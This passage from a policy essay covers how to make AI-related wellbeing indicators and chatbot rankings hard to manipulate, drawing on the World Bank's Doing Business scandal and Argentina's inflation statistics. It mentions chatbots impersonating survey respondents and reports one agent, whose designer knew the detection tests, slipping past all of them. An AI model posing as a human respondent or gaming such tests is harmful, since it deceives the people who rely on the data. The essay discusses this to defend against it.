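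A dashboard would be harder to game if its publisher surveyed randomly selected users, including some who had stopped using the product, instead of relying on those who choose to leave a rating. The publisher would ask them the ladder question weeks later. Better still, it would randomly assign volunteers to chatbots. Detecting a difference of 0.1 rungs takes 6,300 people per group, so comparing ten chatbots would take 63,000. With fewer people, the publisher should place products in broad tiers instead of ranking them, because ranks exaggerate small differences, as the World Bank's did with China's one-point difference.

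The product scores should also remain separate from the national indicator. One company can easily raise its own users' ratings but can hardly change a country's average life evaluation. The national indicator is therefore harder to game, unless officials start to reward companies for raising it.

### Defences and their costs

The best protection against fake respondents is a probability sample, because the pollster chooses whom to ask. Someone trying to add 250 fakes would first have to get the pollster to select them. Visits or video calls could confirm that the selected people exist, although some of them might still let a chatbot fill in the form. A probability sample costs much more than an opt-in one, and identity checks could drive away people who distrust technology, a group that survey panels may already miss.

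Unpublished questions make it harder to coach respondents or train a product for the survey. The publisher could ask everyone the ladder question, ask a random quarter of them unpublished questions about their lives as well, and replace the unpublished questions every few years. If ladder scores rose while answers to the unpublished questions stayed the same, the publisher would have reason to investigate. However, results from a quarter of the sample have twice the standard error, and each new question must run alongside the old one for a while. Tests for AI respondents should change too. Zhang and colleagues caught every agent whose designers did not know the tests, but they did not catch any of the runs by the one agent whose designer knew them.

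Dividing the work among several organisations also helps, but only if they do not depend on the same source of money. Argentina's provinces published their own inflation figures until seven that relied on federal funds announced that they would stop. The government also threatened independent economists with fines and prison. Cavallo collected his prices from outside the country, where the government could not interfere. For an AI indicator, a university abroad could keep a copy of the data and run its own small survey. AI companies might contribute to a common fund, but none should be able to withdraw its money after a bad result. The World Bank sold governments advice on their scores, and the indicator's publisher should not do the same with companies. Duplicating staff and surveys is expensive, and the organisations' results will sometimes differ even when nobody has manipulated them.

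Rules fixed in advance limit what a publisher can do after seeing the results. They should cover which figure is the headline, who can approve a late change and how to exclude suspected fakes. Exclusions can change the result a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues asked MTurk respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.33, but it fell to 1.22 once they excluded everyone who had failed a test. A publisher free to choose the tests afterwards could pick those that gave the result it wanted. New methods, like other revisions, should wait for the next edition. This means, however, that the publisher may have to release a figure it knows is flawed, with a corrected one beside it.

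Analysts can compare the headline figure with measures that nobody has a reason to influence, which takes little extra work if those measures already exist. For wellbeing, they could include time-use diaries, hospital admissions for self-harm and less prominent survey questions. As with Argentina's deflator, the warning sign is that a relationship held for years and then changed when the headline figure became important. Such a change does not prove manipulation, because AI might improve people's moods without affecting the other measures. These comparisons also become less useful once they are well known.

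An outside auditor can then investigate the gap. For the World Bank's inquiry into Doing Business, lawyers collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 and interviewed more than three dozen people. Reading a few dozen late changes each year would take far less work. The auditor should report to someone other than the indicator's managers, and staff need a safe way to contact the auditor directly.

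### Openness and secrecy

Some of these defences require secrecy, while others require outsiders to see how the publisher produced its figures. The World Bank's own remedies conflicted in this way. Its internal audit led to a plan to recirculate late data changes within the Bank at least two weeks before publication, giving more people a chance to object. Machen and colleagues suggested keeping the rankings within the team until the report was final, to limit who could apply pressure. A publisher can do both by showing reviewers each change and the reason for it, but not the resulting rank.

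Argentina's case suggests which parts of an indicator to publish and which to keep secret. Cavallo could rebuild the official index because the statistical office had published its weights and methods. But the identities of the sampled shops were worth hiding, because a government that knew them could pressure their owners. The producers of an AI indicator should likewise publish its formulas, weights, code and exclusion rules, but keep secret the names of its respondents, the accounts its text index follows, and the questions and AI tests currently in use.

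Most of this secrecy can be temporary. The publisher could release retired questions and tests after two years, together with anonymized answers, so that outsiders could recalculate the old figures. To prove that it had not changed the questions or rules since the survey began, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing them that day. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any later edit would change the code. Respondents' names and accounts would stay secret permanently, since releasing them would endanger people's privacy and make the survey harder to repeat.

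A two-year delay would also let a false figure influence decisions for two years. The auditor and a few outside researchers should therefore see everything before publication, under an agreement not to disclose the questions or tests. They should be free to say publicly that a figure is wrong, even if they cannot yet publish all the evidence.
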